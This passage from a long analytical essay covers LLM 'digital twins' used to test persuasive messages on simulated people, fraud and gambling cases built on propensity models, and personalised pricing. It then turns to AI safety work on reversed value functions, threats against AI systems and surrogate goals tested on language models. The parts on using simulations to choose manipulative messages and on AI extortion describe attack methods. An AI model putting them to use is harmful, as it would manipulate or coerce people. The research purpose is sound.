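A language model can also simulate a particular person. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) built simulations of 1,052 American adults. Each person talked to an AI interviewer for about two hours about their life and views, then completed surveys and played economic games for real money. In a revised version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 read this material and answered further questions as that person would.

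The researchers withheld the answers they wanted to predict and removed survey questions that overlapped with the interview. Because people don't always give the same answer twice, everyone also repeated the tests two weeks later. The table shows how many survey answers each method matched, and its average error in the games on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Basis of the prediction | Survey answers matched | Error in games |
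|---|---|---|
| Commonest survey answer, or average game choice | 59.3% | 0.28 |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 0.27 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.28 |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 0.29 |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.29 |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.21 |

Researchers often divide a simulation's accuracy by how consistently people repeat their own answers. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) cites an earlier figure of 85% for simulations based on interviews. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset covering more than 2,000 people, reports 88%. Park and colleagues' best simulation scores 92% on this measure, but giving everyone the most common answer scores 75% without using any information about individuals. Measuring from that baseline is more informative, and their best simulation covered about two-thirds of the distance from it to people's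 own consistency.

The economic games are closer to what an attacker would want to predict, because players decide whether to trust someone with their money. No simulation, including those built from interviews and surveys, predicted these choices appreciably better than assuming that everyone would make the average choice, partly because the simulated people were too rational. Dezfouli and colleagues' small network had helped steer investors in a similar game, but it had learned from people's choices in that game. People's interview answers seem to be a better guide to their opinions than to what they will do with money.

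Park and colleagues also repeated five published experiments on both the people and their simulations. The best simulations typically exaggerated the effects about fivefold but ranked them in roughly the right order, with a correlation of 0.92 between simulated and real effect sizes. An attacker choosing between messages needs only the order, though five experiments are too few to show that simulations would usually get it right.

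Imitating the method wouldn't require a two-hour interview. When the researchers randomly removed 80% of each transcript, the simulations still matched 67.1% of survey answers, compared with 69.4% for the full transcripts. Simulations based on bullet-point summaries matched 68.7%. An assistant's stored notes about its user are similar to these summaries, though the researchers didn't test them.

Simulations can also predict people's average opinions well without predicting how individuals differ. In one part of *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), people and their simulations rated how badly different uses of personal data, such as targeted advertising, would violate their privacy. The simulations ranked the practices in nearly the same order as the people did on average, with a correlation of 0.88. But within each practice, the correlation between people's ratings and those of their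 own simulations was close to zero. Someone with these simulations could predict which practices people would object to most on average, but couldn't identify who would object most to a particular practice.

### From the simulation to the real person

Dezfouli and colleagues practised steering a model of people in general and then steered new people. The equivalent for an individual would be to try many messages on a simulation of one person and then send that person the best one. Several of the simulation studies tested part of this process, but none carried out all of it.

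*Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness Using Large Language Model-Based Digital Twins* (Han, Devkota and colleagues, 2026) came close to choosing a message for each person. The study used ratings from 301 young smokers, who had each scored ten messages about quitting. A language model received a smoker's profile and seven of their ratings, then predicted the other three. The best versions predicted the exact score on a five-point scale 45% to 49% of the time, compared with at most 39% for methods without the person's earlier ratings. When the scale was reduced to negative, neutral and positive, accuracy was 66% to 75%.

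Seven ratings helped noticeably, which suggests an attacker might not need much data. But the researchers did not send the chosen messages to anyone, and a smoker may rate a message highly without quitting.

Predicting how a message will change someone's mind may be harder than predicting how they will rate it. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) reports an experiment in which people gave their opinions on a topic before and after reading three comments about it. A language model then simulated each participant, using their initial opinion, demographic details, personality answers and the same comments. The simulations had difficulty reproducing how the participants' opinions changed.

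Other researchers already use simulated listeners to develop persuaders. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) provides 120 practice scenarios in which the simulated listener resists for a particular reason, such as a threat to their identity or a dislike of being told what to do.

Two studies tried the same persuaders on simulations and on people. In one, *Ψ-Bench* (2026), a persuader talked to real people and to simulations built from those people's descriptions of themselves, and its scores were similar with both. However, an AI judge assigned the scores after reading the conversations, so the result shows that the conversations looked alike, not that the people and their simulations changed their minds in similar ways.

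*DiPS* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2026) reports a less reassuring result for anyone who relies on simulations. The study compared three persuaders that tried to get residents to leave their homes before a wildfire. One used a language model with no special preparation, one drew on examples from earlier conversations, and one, also called DiPS, learned to switch between styles of persuasion. With simulated residents, their success rates were 81%, 78% and 63%, respectively. With people playing the residents, the rates were 74%, 68% and 79%, so DiPS went from last to first.

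Across all characters, DiPS succeeded in 44 of 54 conversations and the unprepared model in 42 of 54, a small difference. The participants were also acting and faced no real fire. Still, anyone choosing a persuader by the simulated results would have rejected DiPS, even though it did at least as well as the others with people.

Even a poor simulation could be worth using if testing messages on it takes little effort. Suppose an attacker writes 1,000 messages, and the simulation's scores for them have a correlation of 0.3 with the person's real reactions. If both follow a bell curve, the top-scoring message will be about 3.2 standard deviations above average in the simulation but only about 1 above average in reality, which is still better than roughly five in six of the messages. With a correlation of 0.1, the real advantage falls to about a third of a standard deviation.

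The actual correlation for messages meant to frighten or defraud a particular person is unknown. It could be lower for the top-scoring messages than for ordinary ones.

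## Fraud, gambling and personalised prices: predictions used against customers

A company with records of millions of purchases can use a propensity model to find and contact people who resemble those who responded last time, without simulating anyone. A criminal case in the United States and a long-running lawsuit in England both concern companies that did this when the people most likely to respond included some of those who could least afford to.

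### Epsilon's lists for mail fraud

Epsilon Data Management, one of the largest marketing companies in the world, received transaction records from its clients, which included charities. Its algorithms used these records and a database of 100 million American households to predict new "responsive buyers", people likely to answer a client's mailings. A charity could use the resulting list to find donors.

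Staff in Epsilon's Direct to Consumer Unit also sold lists to people who ran mail frauds. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Marketing Company Agrees to Pay $150 Million for Facilitating Elder Fraud Schemes* describes mass-produced letters that promised each recipient large prize winnings or a personal psychic service in return for a fee. People who paid got nothing of value. Epsilon admitted that employees had knowingly made such sales from July 2008 to July 2017, and that the unit had sold data on more than 30 million consumers to fraudulent schemes. The employees kept selling even though they knew the authorities had arrested, charged or convicted some of these clients and others like them.

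A fraud of this kind may need a good mailing list to make money. Suppose, as an invented example, that each letter costs 50 cents to send and each victim pays $40. If one household in 200 falls for it, the fraudster spends $100 on 200 letters and gets $40 back. If a better list raises the rate to one in 40, the same letter sent to 200 households brings in $200, enough to cover that mailing and another like it.

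Fraudsters could improve their lists further by training the model on the results of each mailing. A record of a charitable donation is useful because it shows that someone opens letters from strangers and sends money, but this is only loosely related to believing in a false prize. A record that someone paid a fee to claim a false prize is a direct example of what the next fraudster wants to predict. Records of people who threw the letter away also help, because the model can learn how they differ from those who paid. Later lists would therefore contain fewer sceptics.

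According to the Justice Department, some of the data the unit sold to fraudsters had come from other fraudulent clients, and the algorithms predicted who was most likely to respond to the frauds. That is good evidence for the loop, although it doesn't show how much each round improved accuracy. Prosecutors didn't have to prove that Epsilon's lists worked better than ordinary ones.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Epsilon Senior Executive and Sales Manager Both Sentenced for Selling Data* reports that one Epsilon client bought nearly 100 lists and used them to take more than $23.7 million from more than 218,000 victims, an average of about $109 each. The scheme defrauded more than 12,000 of them over 20 times each, and Epsilon's data showed the repeated payments. Someone who has fallen for the same trick 20 times looks like a loyal customer in sales records, so a model trained to predict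 payments would put that person near the top of the next list.

The schemes disproportionately affected elderly and other vulnerable people. If older people or people with failing memories paid more often, a model trained on payments would favour whatever in their records distinguished them, even if nobody had programmed it to look for vulnerability.

Epsilon settled its criminal charge in 2021 by agreeing to pay $150 million, including $127.5 million for victims, and to tighten its controls on data sales. By 2024 the compensation scheme had returned $122 million to more than 200,000 people. AARP's *Big Data Firm Helped Fraudsters Pull Off Sweepstakes, Astrology Scams* reports that the advertising group Publicis bought Epsilon in 2019, after the conduct that led to the charge, and that the previous owner covered the costs.

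Individual employees also faced charges. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Senior Executive and Former Sales Manager Convicted of Selling Data* describes the two-week trial in 2024 of Robert Reger, who had built and led the unit, and David Lytle, who had recruited many of its fraudulent clients. The jury convicted both men of conspiracy and seven counts of mail fraud. It also convicted Reger of six counts of wire fraud and Lytle of 12. The court sentenced Reger to 120 months in prison and Lytle to 48. Another former vice president, Steven Fritz Kessler, had pleaded guilty to conspiracy in 2018.

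The convictions depended on what these people knew about their clients, since the algorithms themselves were legal.

### Sky Betting and a "high-value" customer

Fraud is easy to judge because nobody wants to pay for a prize that doesn't exist. Gambling is harder because betting is legal and some customers ask for the offers. A lawsuit against Sky Betting and Gaming, a large British bookmaker, concerns a problem gambler who had ticked the boxes to receive marketing messages and wanted them.

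The courts call him RTM to protect his identity. His claim covered a period of about two years from 2017, and by early 2019 he had overcome his gambling problem. He argued that the company had profiled him and sent him personalised marketing without valid consent, and that this made him gamble more, lose more and suffer distress.

Evidence in the case showed that the company kept around 500 continuously updated data points on each customer. Decision Marketing's *High Court rules against 'parasitic' online ad profiling* describes some of the propensity models built from them. One predicted whether a customer who bet before matches would also bet during them, so that marketers could pick out people receptive to encouragement. Another predicted whether bingo players would try side games. The company also flagged customers who were abnormally active in a particular game to improve its offers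 to them.

Computer Weekly's *High Court* quotes the trial judge describing "something of a continuous feedback loop" in which customers' responses to Sky Betting's marketing informed its later marketing. This resembles the loop that fraudsters' records could create at Epsilon, except that Sky Betting was selling a lawful service and its customers got the bets they paid for.

The company's witnesses accepted that some of its most attractive "high-value" customers might also be those most at risk of harm. Its models classed RTM as high-value, but its safety checks never rated him risky enough to stop the marketing. The judge found that the financial triggers for stopping it were too high for a man of his modest means to realistically reach, even when he was spending all the money he could get. For example, a trigger of £10,000 a month would flag a wealthy customer who had an expensive month,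 but not someone who earned £2,000 and lost all of it.

Some further details come from press reports, not the judge's findings. The Guardian reported that the claimant received more than 1,300 marketing emails over two years, consistent with the average of two a day in the court's account. Decision Marketing put his losses at more than £45,000 over ten years, a much longer period than his claim covered.

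#### The ruling in his favour

In January 2025, Mrs Justice Collins Rice ruled for RTM in the High Court. UK Human Rights Blog's *Gambling with Consent* (2025) describes the three parts of her test for consent: what the person actually thought and wanted, how freely they made the choice, and what evidence of consent the company had. RTM had clicked "accept and close" without thinking or reading the terms. The judge held that his gambling problem had impaired his choices to a real degree, so his consent was not free enough to count. She ruled that the profiling and marketing were unlawful.

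She accepted that he "wanted the direct marketing material – even perhaps craved it". She also believed that he was astounded to learn how extensively the company had used his behaviour to market to him. A preference model trained on his clicks could have predicted his responses perfectly, but the dispute was over whether responding in that state amounted to agreeing.

The judge confined her decision to the facts and period of the case, and noted that the industry had since changed its practices. But Swansea University's *Nine in 10 UK gambling websites breaching data privacy law, study finds* (2026) reports that 86% of licensed sites were in breach, although a site can break data protection law without singling out problem gamblers.

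#### The appeals

In April 2026 the Court of Appeal overturned the ruling for RTM on all five grounds that the company had raised (*RTM v Bonne Terre Limited & Anor*, 2026). The court held that the test for consent is objective. Under this test, a company must show that the person clearly indicated agreement, and that the indication was freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. It doesn't have to prove what was in the person's mind, and whether the person was vulnerable doesn't matter for this purpose.

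One practical objection to the High Court's subjective test was that a company can design a clear form but can't know what each customer is thinking, so any consent might later turn out to be invalid. The appeal judges also thought it odd that someone with the legal capacity to decide could deliberately agree to something and still not have consented.

The judges held that what Sky Betting and Gaming knew was irrelevant to the customer's consent. They also noted that the trial judge had not found that the company had grounds to know he was a problem gambler. SBC News' *Sky Betting and Gaming data consent case to return to High Court* (2026) wrongly summarised the decision as meaning that the company could not have known that his gambling affected his consent.

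They did suggest that the company's knowledge might matter to a separate argument, that it is unfair to process a customer's data when the company knows, or should know, that something has compromised the customer's ability to choose. RTM's claims that the processing was unfair and broke other data protection principles were still unresolved after the appeal.

The trial judge had linked the personalised emails to cookies, the small files that websites use to track visitors. The Court of Appeal found no evidence for this and said that the company built its profiles mainly from customers' transactions. So a customer who refused all cookies would still have supplied most of the data for their profile by betting.

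Lopez (2026), in *Court of Appeal clears the water for gambling marketers*, reports that the appeal judges decided for themselves that RTM had validly consented to the marketing, and sent the remaining claims to a different High Court judge. Lopez is a partner at the law firm that represented the company, but RTM's next appeal supports this account. RTM is asking the UK Supreme Court whether consent has a subjective element, when an appeal court may decide an issue without hearing from one side, and when it may send a case to a new judge (*Hestview Limited and another (Respondents) v RTM (Appellant)*, UK Supreme Court, 2026). The court gave him permission to appeal on part of this in September 2026.

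The meaning of consent could therefore change again. No court has yet decided whether the marketing made RTM lose more money, because the trial judge postponed all questions of compensation. The best evidence on that point is the Australian experiment in which bettors who opted out of bookmakers' messages spent less, though it didn't test targeting.

In *Ashton suicide ruling narrows route to negligence claims against gambling operators*, Evans (2026) reports a legal expert's view that the ruling on the death of Luke Ashton, a Betfair customer, narrows the circumstances in which a court can hold that an operator knew about a customer's gambling disorder. If liability depends on that knowledge, a bookmaker has a legal reason to avoid checking which customers have the disorder. It may have the data to identify them but train its models only to find customers who will bet more.

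### Prices set from a predicted limit

A seller can also use a preference model to estimate the most each customer would pay. For example, Priya would pay up to 100 for headphones and Tom up to 60. If the seller charges everyone 70, Priya buys them for 30 less than her limit and Tom goes without.

Now the seller predicts each person's limit. It estimates Priya's limit at 95 and charges her that, so her gain falls from 30 to 5. It estimates Tom's at 55 and charges him that, so he can now buy the headphones and also gains 5. The results below assume that each pair costs the seller 40.

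| | Everyone pays 70 | Each pays their predicted limit |
|---|---|---|
| Priya's gain | 30 | 5 |
| Tom's gain | 0 | 5 |
| Seller's profit | 30 | 70 |
| Total | 60 | 80 |

The total rises by 20 because Tom now gets headphones that he values at 20 more than they cost to make. But the seller's profit more than doubles, while the buyers' combined gain falls from 30 to 10 because Priya loses more under the new system than Tom gains.

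In practice, nobody can observe Priya's limit. A seller can estimate it by offering different prices to different customers at random, recording who buys, and training a model to predict the probability that a given customer will buy at a given price. It then chooses the price with the highest expected profit:

expected profit = (price − cost) × probability of buying at that price

Suppose the product costs the seller 40, and the model predicts that customers like Priya have a 90% chance of buying at 70 and a 60% chance at 95. The expected profit per customer is 30 × 0.9 = 27 at the lower price and 55 × 0.6 = 33 at the higher one. The seller will charge 95 even though it expects to lose four in ten of these customers. Some of them would have paid 70, so personalised prices can exclude people as well as bring them in.

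Competition limits personalised pricing. If another shop sells the same headphones to everybody for 70, Priya can buy them there, and an estimate of the most she would pay is worth little. The estimate is most valuable when she is in a hurry, doesn't compare prices or has nowhere else to go. Someone may be willing to pay a high price because they are rich, or because they need the product urgently, for example when their boiler breaks in January.

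#### A field experiment

The economists Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra tested personalised prices with ZipRecruiter, an online recruitment company, in *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (2023). The company had been charging new business customers $99 a month. The researchers offered randomly chosen prices to potential customers, trained a model on these customers' decisions and what they had told the company about themselves, and then tested the model's prices on new customers.

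A better single price for everybody would have raised expected profit by 55%. Personalised prices raised it 19% above that level, for a total increase of 86%. So most of the improvement came from discovering that the company had been charging too little, which didn't require any information about individuals.

Compared with the better single price, personalised prices left more than 60% of customers better off, but customers as a group were worse off. Many people made modest gains while a smaller number lost more, as in the example of Tom and Priya. Personalised prices look worse for customers when compared with the $99 they would have paid before the experiment. The buyers were businesses with jobs to fill. Households buying medicine or a flight to a funeral might respond quite differently.

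#### What regulators have found

There is less evidence about how often shops do this to consumers. In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission published initial findings from documents supplied by six companies that provide pricing tools and advice. These companies had worked with at least 250 clients, from grocery to clothing retailers. The staff found that the tools could tailor prices or promotions using details such as a person's location, browsing history, mouse movements and abandoned shopping baskets.

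The staff used hypothetical examples to protect confidential information. In one, a shop identifies a customer as a new parent and puts more expensive baby thermometers on the first page of their search results. The price of each thermometer hasn't changed, but the parent may well pay more. This steering is harder to spot than a personal price, because two customers who compare the same thermometer will see the same price.

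The findings identify the information that can be used to personalise prices and show that companies sell this capability. They don't establish how many shoppers paid more or by how much. Commissioners who opposed releasing the findings considered the release premature.

#### Wages

The same method can be used to set pay, by predicting the least a worker will accept instead of the most a customer will pay. Suppose a delivery platform normally pays couriers 10 for a trip, and one courier would accept 6. If the platform predicts a limit of 7 and offers that, the courier's gain falls from 4 to 1. Another courier wouldn't do the trip for less than 12. If the customer is paying 15, the platform can offer that courier 13 and still make money.

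Personalised prices can help people with little money, since a seller may have to offer them a discount to make a sale. Personalised wages are more likely to hurt them. Someone who needs to pay the rent on Friday will accept less than someone with savings, so an employer that bases its offers on accurate predictions of what each worker will accept offers the least to those who most need the money.

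Drawing on research among ride-hailing drivers, the legal scholar Veena Dubal argues in *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* (2023) that companies use formulas workers can't see to pay them different hourly rates for broadly similar work. Drivers can tell from experience that their pay varies unpredictably, but not whether the software has estimated the lowest sum each of them would take, since location and demand also affect pay. Finding out would require access to the companies' models or a carefully controlled comparison of offers.

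### Accurate predictions and opposed interests

These models could be used against customers without reversing their predictions. Epsilon's lists contained people who were likely to pay, Sky Betting's models predicted who was likely to bet, and a pricing model estimates what people are willing to spend. Each prediction is useful to the company because it is accurate, and the harm comes from what happens to customers when they respond.

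When a customer responds to an offer for an honest product, both the seller and the customer usually gain, so better predictions of who will respond help both. But everyone who responds to a false prize letter loses by it. In the example of the 200 letters, the better list raised the number of victims from one to five, and a more accurate model of the same kind would have found more.

Reversing the predictions of Epsilon's model would have protected the people it described, because the letters would have gone to the households least likely to pay. The fraudsters would have lost money on postage. Anyone who uses such a model to get money from people therefore has a strong reason not to reverse it.

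This partly explains why the documented harm to real people comes mostly from unreversed models. OpenAI's accidental reversal in 2019 produced obscene text for one night, and nobody made the molecules that the reversed toxicity predictor proposed. In the best-documented case with victims, Epsilon's, hundreds of thousands of people lost money to schemes that used ordinary marketing software. The Sky Betting litigation concerns the same kind of model, though it remains undecided whether the model added to RTM's losses.

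Known cases probably overrepresent fraud compared with misuse meant to hurt someone. Fraud leaves financial records and victims who want their money back. Someone who reversed a preference model to torment a former partner might leave only a few cruel messages, and neither the victim nor the police would have much reason to suspect that a model had chosen the messages. The lack of known cases is therefore weak evidence that such misuse is rare. The profit motive for fraud is a better reason to expect fraud to be more common.

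This sort of targeting is also defensible when it benefits customers. A charity that can predict who will donate spends less on postage and more on its work, and people who have no interest get fewer letters. A shop that knows someone has just had a baby can send a useful discount. Banning every prediction of response would remove these benefits along with the harm, and would probably favour companies rich enough to advertise to everybody.

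A customer's response to an offer is poor evidence that they benefited from it. RTM responded to offers for a product that he later sued over, and more than 12,000 people responded over 20 times to a single fraud. To find out whether its targeting helped customers, a company would have to check what happened afterwards, such as whether they asked for refunds, fell into debt or said a month later that they were glad they had bought the product.

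The same data can also be used to protect people. A bookmaker that can predict who will accept a bonus bet can probably also estimate who is losing control, and stop sending them offers. Sky Betting had a system for suppressing marketing to customers at risk, but its financial triggers were set too high for RTM to reach. Triggers based on what each customer could afford might have identified him, but the company would also have lost some of the customers it considered most valuable.

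## Threats and sign errors in systems that learn human values

The models in the fraud and gambling cases each predicted something narrow, such as who would answer a letter, whereas value learning aims to cover what people value in general. In *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, a short essay last revised in 2017, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that developers of the first very capable AI systems should not attempt this, because a complete account of what people value also identifies what they would find worst.

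### A short path to the worst outcome

In a well-known AI safety thought experiment, a machine told to make paperclips turns the whole universe into paperclips. This kills everyone, though the machine has no interest in hurting them. Yudkowsky uses the term hyperexistential risk for AI systems that would do something worse, a "fate worse than death", such as keeping people alive in order to torment them.

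His argument starts from a system that contains V, a function that scores every possible outcome by how good it is for people. The system needs V to find the best outcomes, but the same function can be used to find the worst one. A programming error, or a cosmic ray that flips one bit of memory, could make the system maximise −V. An extortionist could exploit V even if the system had no errors. The system will work hardest to prevent the outcome with the lowest score, so threatening to cause that outcome puts the most pressure on it.

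A single sign error would make a calculator give −34 instead of 34 for 17 + 17, and engineers deal with this by preventing errors. Yudkowsky accepts that this may be the best available approach to ordinary catastrophes, because any AI powerful enough to save the world could destroy it if its internal limits failed. He thinks fates worse than death are easier to avoid, because most simple goals, pursued to excess, would kill people but do nothing worse. To cause a worse fate, an AI would have to aim at a small set of particular outcomes, and developers can avoid giving it the information that identifies them.

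Yudkowsky argues that a system should be designed so that no small change would make it seek a fate worse than death, a safety margin he calls "separation from hyperexistential risk." An early system should therefore carry out limited tasks and avoid any effect on the world that its operators haven't approved. Reversing its goal might still kill everyone, but the system would contain nothing that identifies a worse outcome.

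The argument depends on how much weight to give very unlikely disasters. Yudkowsky doesn't estimate the chance of such an error, but holds that even a tiny chance is worth avoiding when the outcome is so bad. Many misplaced minus signs would only break the system. For example, if the sign changed on a bonus for trying new strategies, the system might never learn to do much. The precaution may also lead to more ordinary mistakes, because the system would know less about what people value.

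### A harmless event as the worst possible

Yudkowsky considers a way to keep V and still protect against reversal. Developers would give the system the goal U = V + W, where W makes a meaningless event the worst possible outcome. His example is a piece of paper bearing a long number generated from the phrase "Nopenopenope" by a standard formula. A reversed system would fill the universe with these papers, and an extortionist would threaten to print them.

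The invented scores below show how this decoy works and one way it fails. Each system chooses the outcome with the highest score in its column.

| Outcome | V | U = V + W | All of U reversed | Only V reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People flourish | 100 | 100 | −100 | −100 |
| Everyone dies, universe of paperclips | −100 | −100 | 100 | 100 |
| Everyone suffers indefinitely | −1,000 | −1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
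| Everyone dies, universe of decoy papers | −100 | −10,100 | 10,100 | −9,900 |

If an error reverses all of U, the system makes the papers, which is no worse for people than making paperclips. If the error reverses only V, the system makes everyone suffer and still avoids making the papers. The second error is plausible when V comes from a learned model and W from separate code. The 2019 bug at OpenAI also reversed, in effect, only part of the goal.

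The penalty in W also has to grow with the number of papers. If a single paper brought W to its lowest possible value, a reversed system could print one and use the rest of the universe to create suffering.

Yudkowsky himself objects that the system would have an incentive to remove W. Almost the only thing that would ever cause these papers to exist is their mention in the system's goal, so the system could prevent them by leaving W out of its successor's goal. The table shows how strong this incentive would be. The decoy works only if the system ranks the papers far below universal suffering, and a system with that ranking would prefer that any future sign error produce the suffering rather than the papers.

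He suggests fixing this by choosing an event that people don't care about but that would happen at least once anyway. Suppose W refers to a crystal of one exact shape that would form naturally ten times in the history of the universe. A successor without W would do nothing to stop those ten crystals from forming, so the system has a reason to keep W. Developers would have to set the weight of W low enough that the system made only a small effort to prevent the crystals and didn't neglect V.

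The repair looks fragile. If there is a one-in-a-million chance that a reversed successor would make a trillion trillion crystals, keeping W prevents ten crystals but leads to a million trillion on average. By its own standards, the system would still do better to delete W unless it was almost certain that no reversal would ever happen.

Tobias Baumann, in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, replies that developers might solve this problem by making the system value keeping its modified goal for its own sake, although a permanent commitment might also block changes that later prove necessary. He adds that the problem may not arise for a system that chooses in advance one policy for every situation, because that policy can be to act as if W mattered.

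Baumann also describes a proposal by Stuart Armstrong that avoids specifying a bad outcome. It gives one excellent outcome a score of 1, another excellent outcome a score of −1 and everything else 0. A system with its sign reversed would aim for the other excellent outcome. But an ordinary day and a massacre would both score 0, so the system would risk a massacre for a slightly better chance of its target outcome.

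### One label for death and everything worse

Yudkowsky prefers not to tell the system which outcomes are worse than death. If it learns from labelled examples, the labellers can give every outcome at least as bad as death the same label, "bad". If the system's goal were then reversed, it would pursue any outcome with that label. Killing everyone would meet that goal, and nothing in the labels would lead the system to favour a worse outcome.

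A reader commenting on another copy of the essay, Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, doubts that a system can learn values without learning disvalues in equal measure. The system has to compare eating a cheeseburger with not eating it to find out whether someone values eating it. The Bradley-Terry formula also relies on comparing two options.

Any single comparison shows which option people like less as well as which they prefer, but the comparisons can cover a limited range. A system trained only on comparisons of recipes can identify the soup people like least, and it gives an extortionist no information about torture. However, models extrapolate. If a system learns that people prefer no headache to a mild one and a mild one to a severe one, it may well infer that more pain is always worse. Reversing its score would then favour extreme pain, although no labeller had ever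 described any.

A single label reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. A classifier trained on one "bad" category usually outputs a confidence score, which may be 99% for a quick death and 99.99% for prolonged torture. A reversed system that maximised this score would choose the torture. Distinctions left out of the labels also remain in the system, because the language model underneath a reward model was already trained on text about wars, prisons and horror films. Yudkowsky acknowledges that a simple accident might still lead a system with merged labels to the true V.

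Another reader, commenting on Arbital, raises the opposite worry, that the system would have too little information. In this reader's view, it would have no preference between an outcome that kills everyone and one that is worse. The reader adds that it would not grant the wish of a severely ill person who begs to die.

Yudkowsky's early system would leave many such choices to its operators, which works if they have time to answer. How much the missing distinction matters depends on what the system is used for. A chatbot that refuses to write either of two vicious messages doesn't need to rank them. A system that helps doctors plan care for dying patients has to compare death with severe suffering every day, and it would be nearly useless if it gave both the same label.

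Yudkowsky's example also assumes that the system contains people's exact values. A learned V would be an approximation, and probably a poor one near its minimum, as with the reward models Christian and colleagues examined. Reversing it might therefore produce a disaster that people would rank well above the worst possible outcome. The inaccuracy gives some protection against accidents, but less as value learning improves. It gives little protection against extortion, because a threat only has to be bad enough to work.

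### How knowledge of preferences helps a threatener

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) describes a business owner called Bob whose rival threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business unless he leaves the local market. Suppose leaving would cost Bob $300 and earn the rival $300. How much the advertisements would hurt depends on whether the rival knows what Bob cares about.

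| What happens | Rival | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 0 |
| Bob gives in | +300 | −300 |
| Bob refuses, and the rival's advertisements miss the mark | −100 | −50 |
| Bob refuses, and the advertisements hit what matters most to him | −100 | −500 |

Bob should give in if the chance that the rival will carry out the threat, multiplied by the harm, is more than $300. A badly aimed threat never meets this condition, since even certain harm would cost him only $50. A well-aimed threat, which would cost him $500, works if Bob thinks the rival is more than 60% likely to carry it out. If the rival could find something that would cost Bob $1,000, that threshold would fall to 30%. Someone who knows what a person fears can therefore succeed with a less believable threat.

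Baumann points out that the choice of threat depends on what the threatener believes the target values, and a stranger without a preference model has to guess those values. An AI system can also be the target. Baumann suggests that if a system controls valuable resources and has inferred what humans prefer, another AI might try to extort it by threatening to violate those preferences, for example by killing people.

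Carrying out a threat is usually a waste once the target has refused. The rival would spend $100 and still not get the market, so Bob can ignore the threat if he expects the rival to realise this. Bob would have reason to believe the threat only if the rival had a reputation for following through or a binding arrangement, such as a program that places the advertisements automatically.

Even a binding threat is worth making only if the target is likely enough to give in. In this example, the rival gains $300 if Bob gives in and loses $100 if he doesn't, so the threat is profitable only if Bob gives in more than 25% of the time. A rival who knows that Bob never gives in has no reason to threaten him.

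But a policy of never yielding is risky for Bob. A rival who hasn't heard of the policy, or doesn't believe it, may make the threat anyway and carry it out. Baumann adds that threateners may punish people for adopting such policies, to discourage others. In preliminary tests by Oesterheld and colleagues, some language models seemed inclined never to give in to threats. The researchers weren't sure whether this was reasonable, and they changed the instructions to get more varied behaviour.

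### Redirecting threats to something harmless

Another option is to change what the threatener has reason to threaten. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* credits Caspar Oesterheld with proposing this in unpublished 2016 work. Baumann published the idea in 2017 and called it a surrogate goal.

Suppose an AI agent negotiates on Bob's behalf, and Bob sets it to give as much weight to preventing his rival from burning $100 as to preventing the rival from spending $100 on hostile advertisements. The rival can now threaten to burn the money instead, at the same cost and with the same chance of success. If the agent refuses and the rival carries out the threat, Bob loses nothing.

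If the agent gives in 80% of the time, the advertising threat costs Bob $340 on average, with $240 from giving in and $100 from the advertisements. The burning threat costs him only the $240. The rival gains $220 on average in both cases, so it has no reason to resist the change. Bob still loses money to extortion, but he avoids the worst result.

This resembles Yudkowsky's decoy, except that the agent only has to consider the harmless event as bad as the original threat. Among other conditions, the surrogate goal must not distort the agent's other decisions, so Baumann suggests a goal about something that hardly ever occurs, such as a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Alternatively, the goal could become active only when someone makes a threat, but then the agent has to distinguish threats from ordinary offers, which is hard.

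The surrogate goal must also be separate from what the person cares about. If the surrogate were "prevent murder", a death threat would attack both goals. Even if the two goals are unrelated, a threatener might attack both to increase the pressure. Baumann therefore recommends a surrogate that can get worse without limit, such as preventing a sphere that counts as worse the larger it is. A threatener who wants more pressure can then threaten to make a larger sphere.

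The rival has to believe that the agent has the new goal. An agent that already has it would rather keep it secret, since revealing it invites threats, so Baumann recommends announcing the change before making it. The two threats should also be about equally attractive to the rival. If burning money were less attractive, the rival would go back to advertisements, and if it were more attractive, Bob would face more threats. The two sides may not know how attractive each threat is, partly because a threatener's costs can be private, and a later article, *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, treats this as a key obstacle.

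Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could follow a surrogate goal. They wrote 101 scenarios with a normal threat, an equally expensive threat to burn money, and a pointless threat, such as to spend the money on pineapple pizzas. In one scenario, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner buy a directory listing. The researchers wanted a model to give in to the burning threat exactly as often as it had originally given in to the normal one.

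Simply telling the models about the surrogate goal worked poorly. Fine-tuning (further training on examples) and a three-step method both worked much better. In the three-step method, the model first checks whether a message contains a burning threat. If it does, the model rewrites the message as a normal threat, then responds to the rewritten version without access to the original.

The three-step method also had the fewest side effects. In situations where someone might burn money for other reasons, it changed the models' behaviour by at most 1% to 5%, compared with about 9% for fine-tuning. But one older model, GPT-3.5, often refused to rewrite the threats, leaving results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios. The study tested only how the target responds, not whether a threatener would believe in the surrogate goal and switch to the harmless threat.

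#### Agreements that make conflict cheaper

A surrogate goal is one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change to how parties bargain that leaves none of them worse off, no matter how they would have bargained without it. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) gives an example in which two countries both want a desert with oil under it. Each appoints a commission that can demand the desert or not, and can send an army or only its leader. If both commissions demand the desert and send armies, the countries fight a devastating war.

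The countries can tell their commissions to leave the armies at home but to treat a clash of demands as if it were a war. The table shows the two countries' payoffs.

| Choices | With armies | Without armies | What the commissions must assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | 1, 1 | −3, −3 |
| One demands, the other refrains | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Both refrain | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

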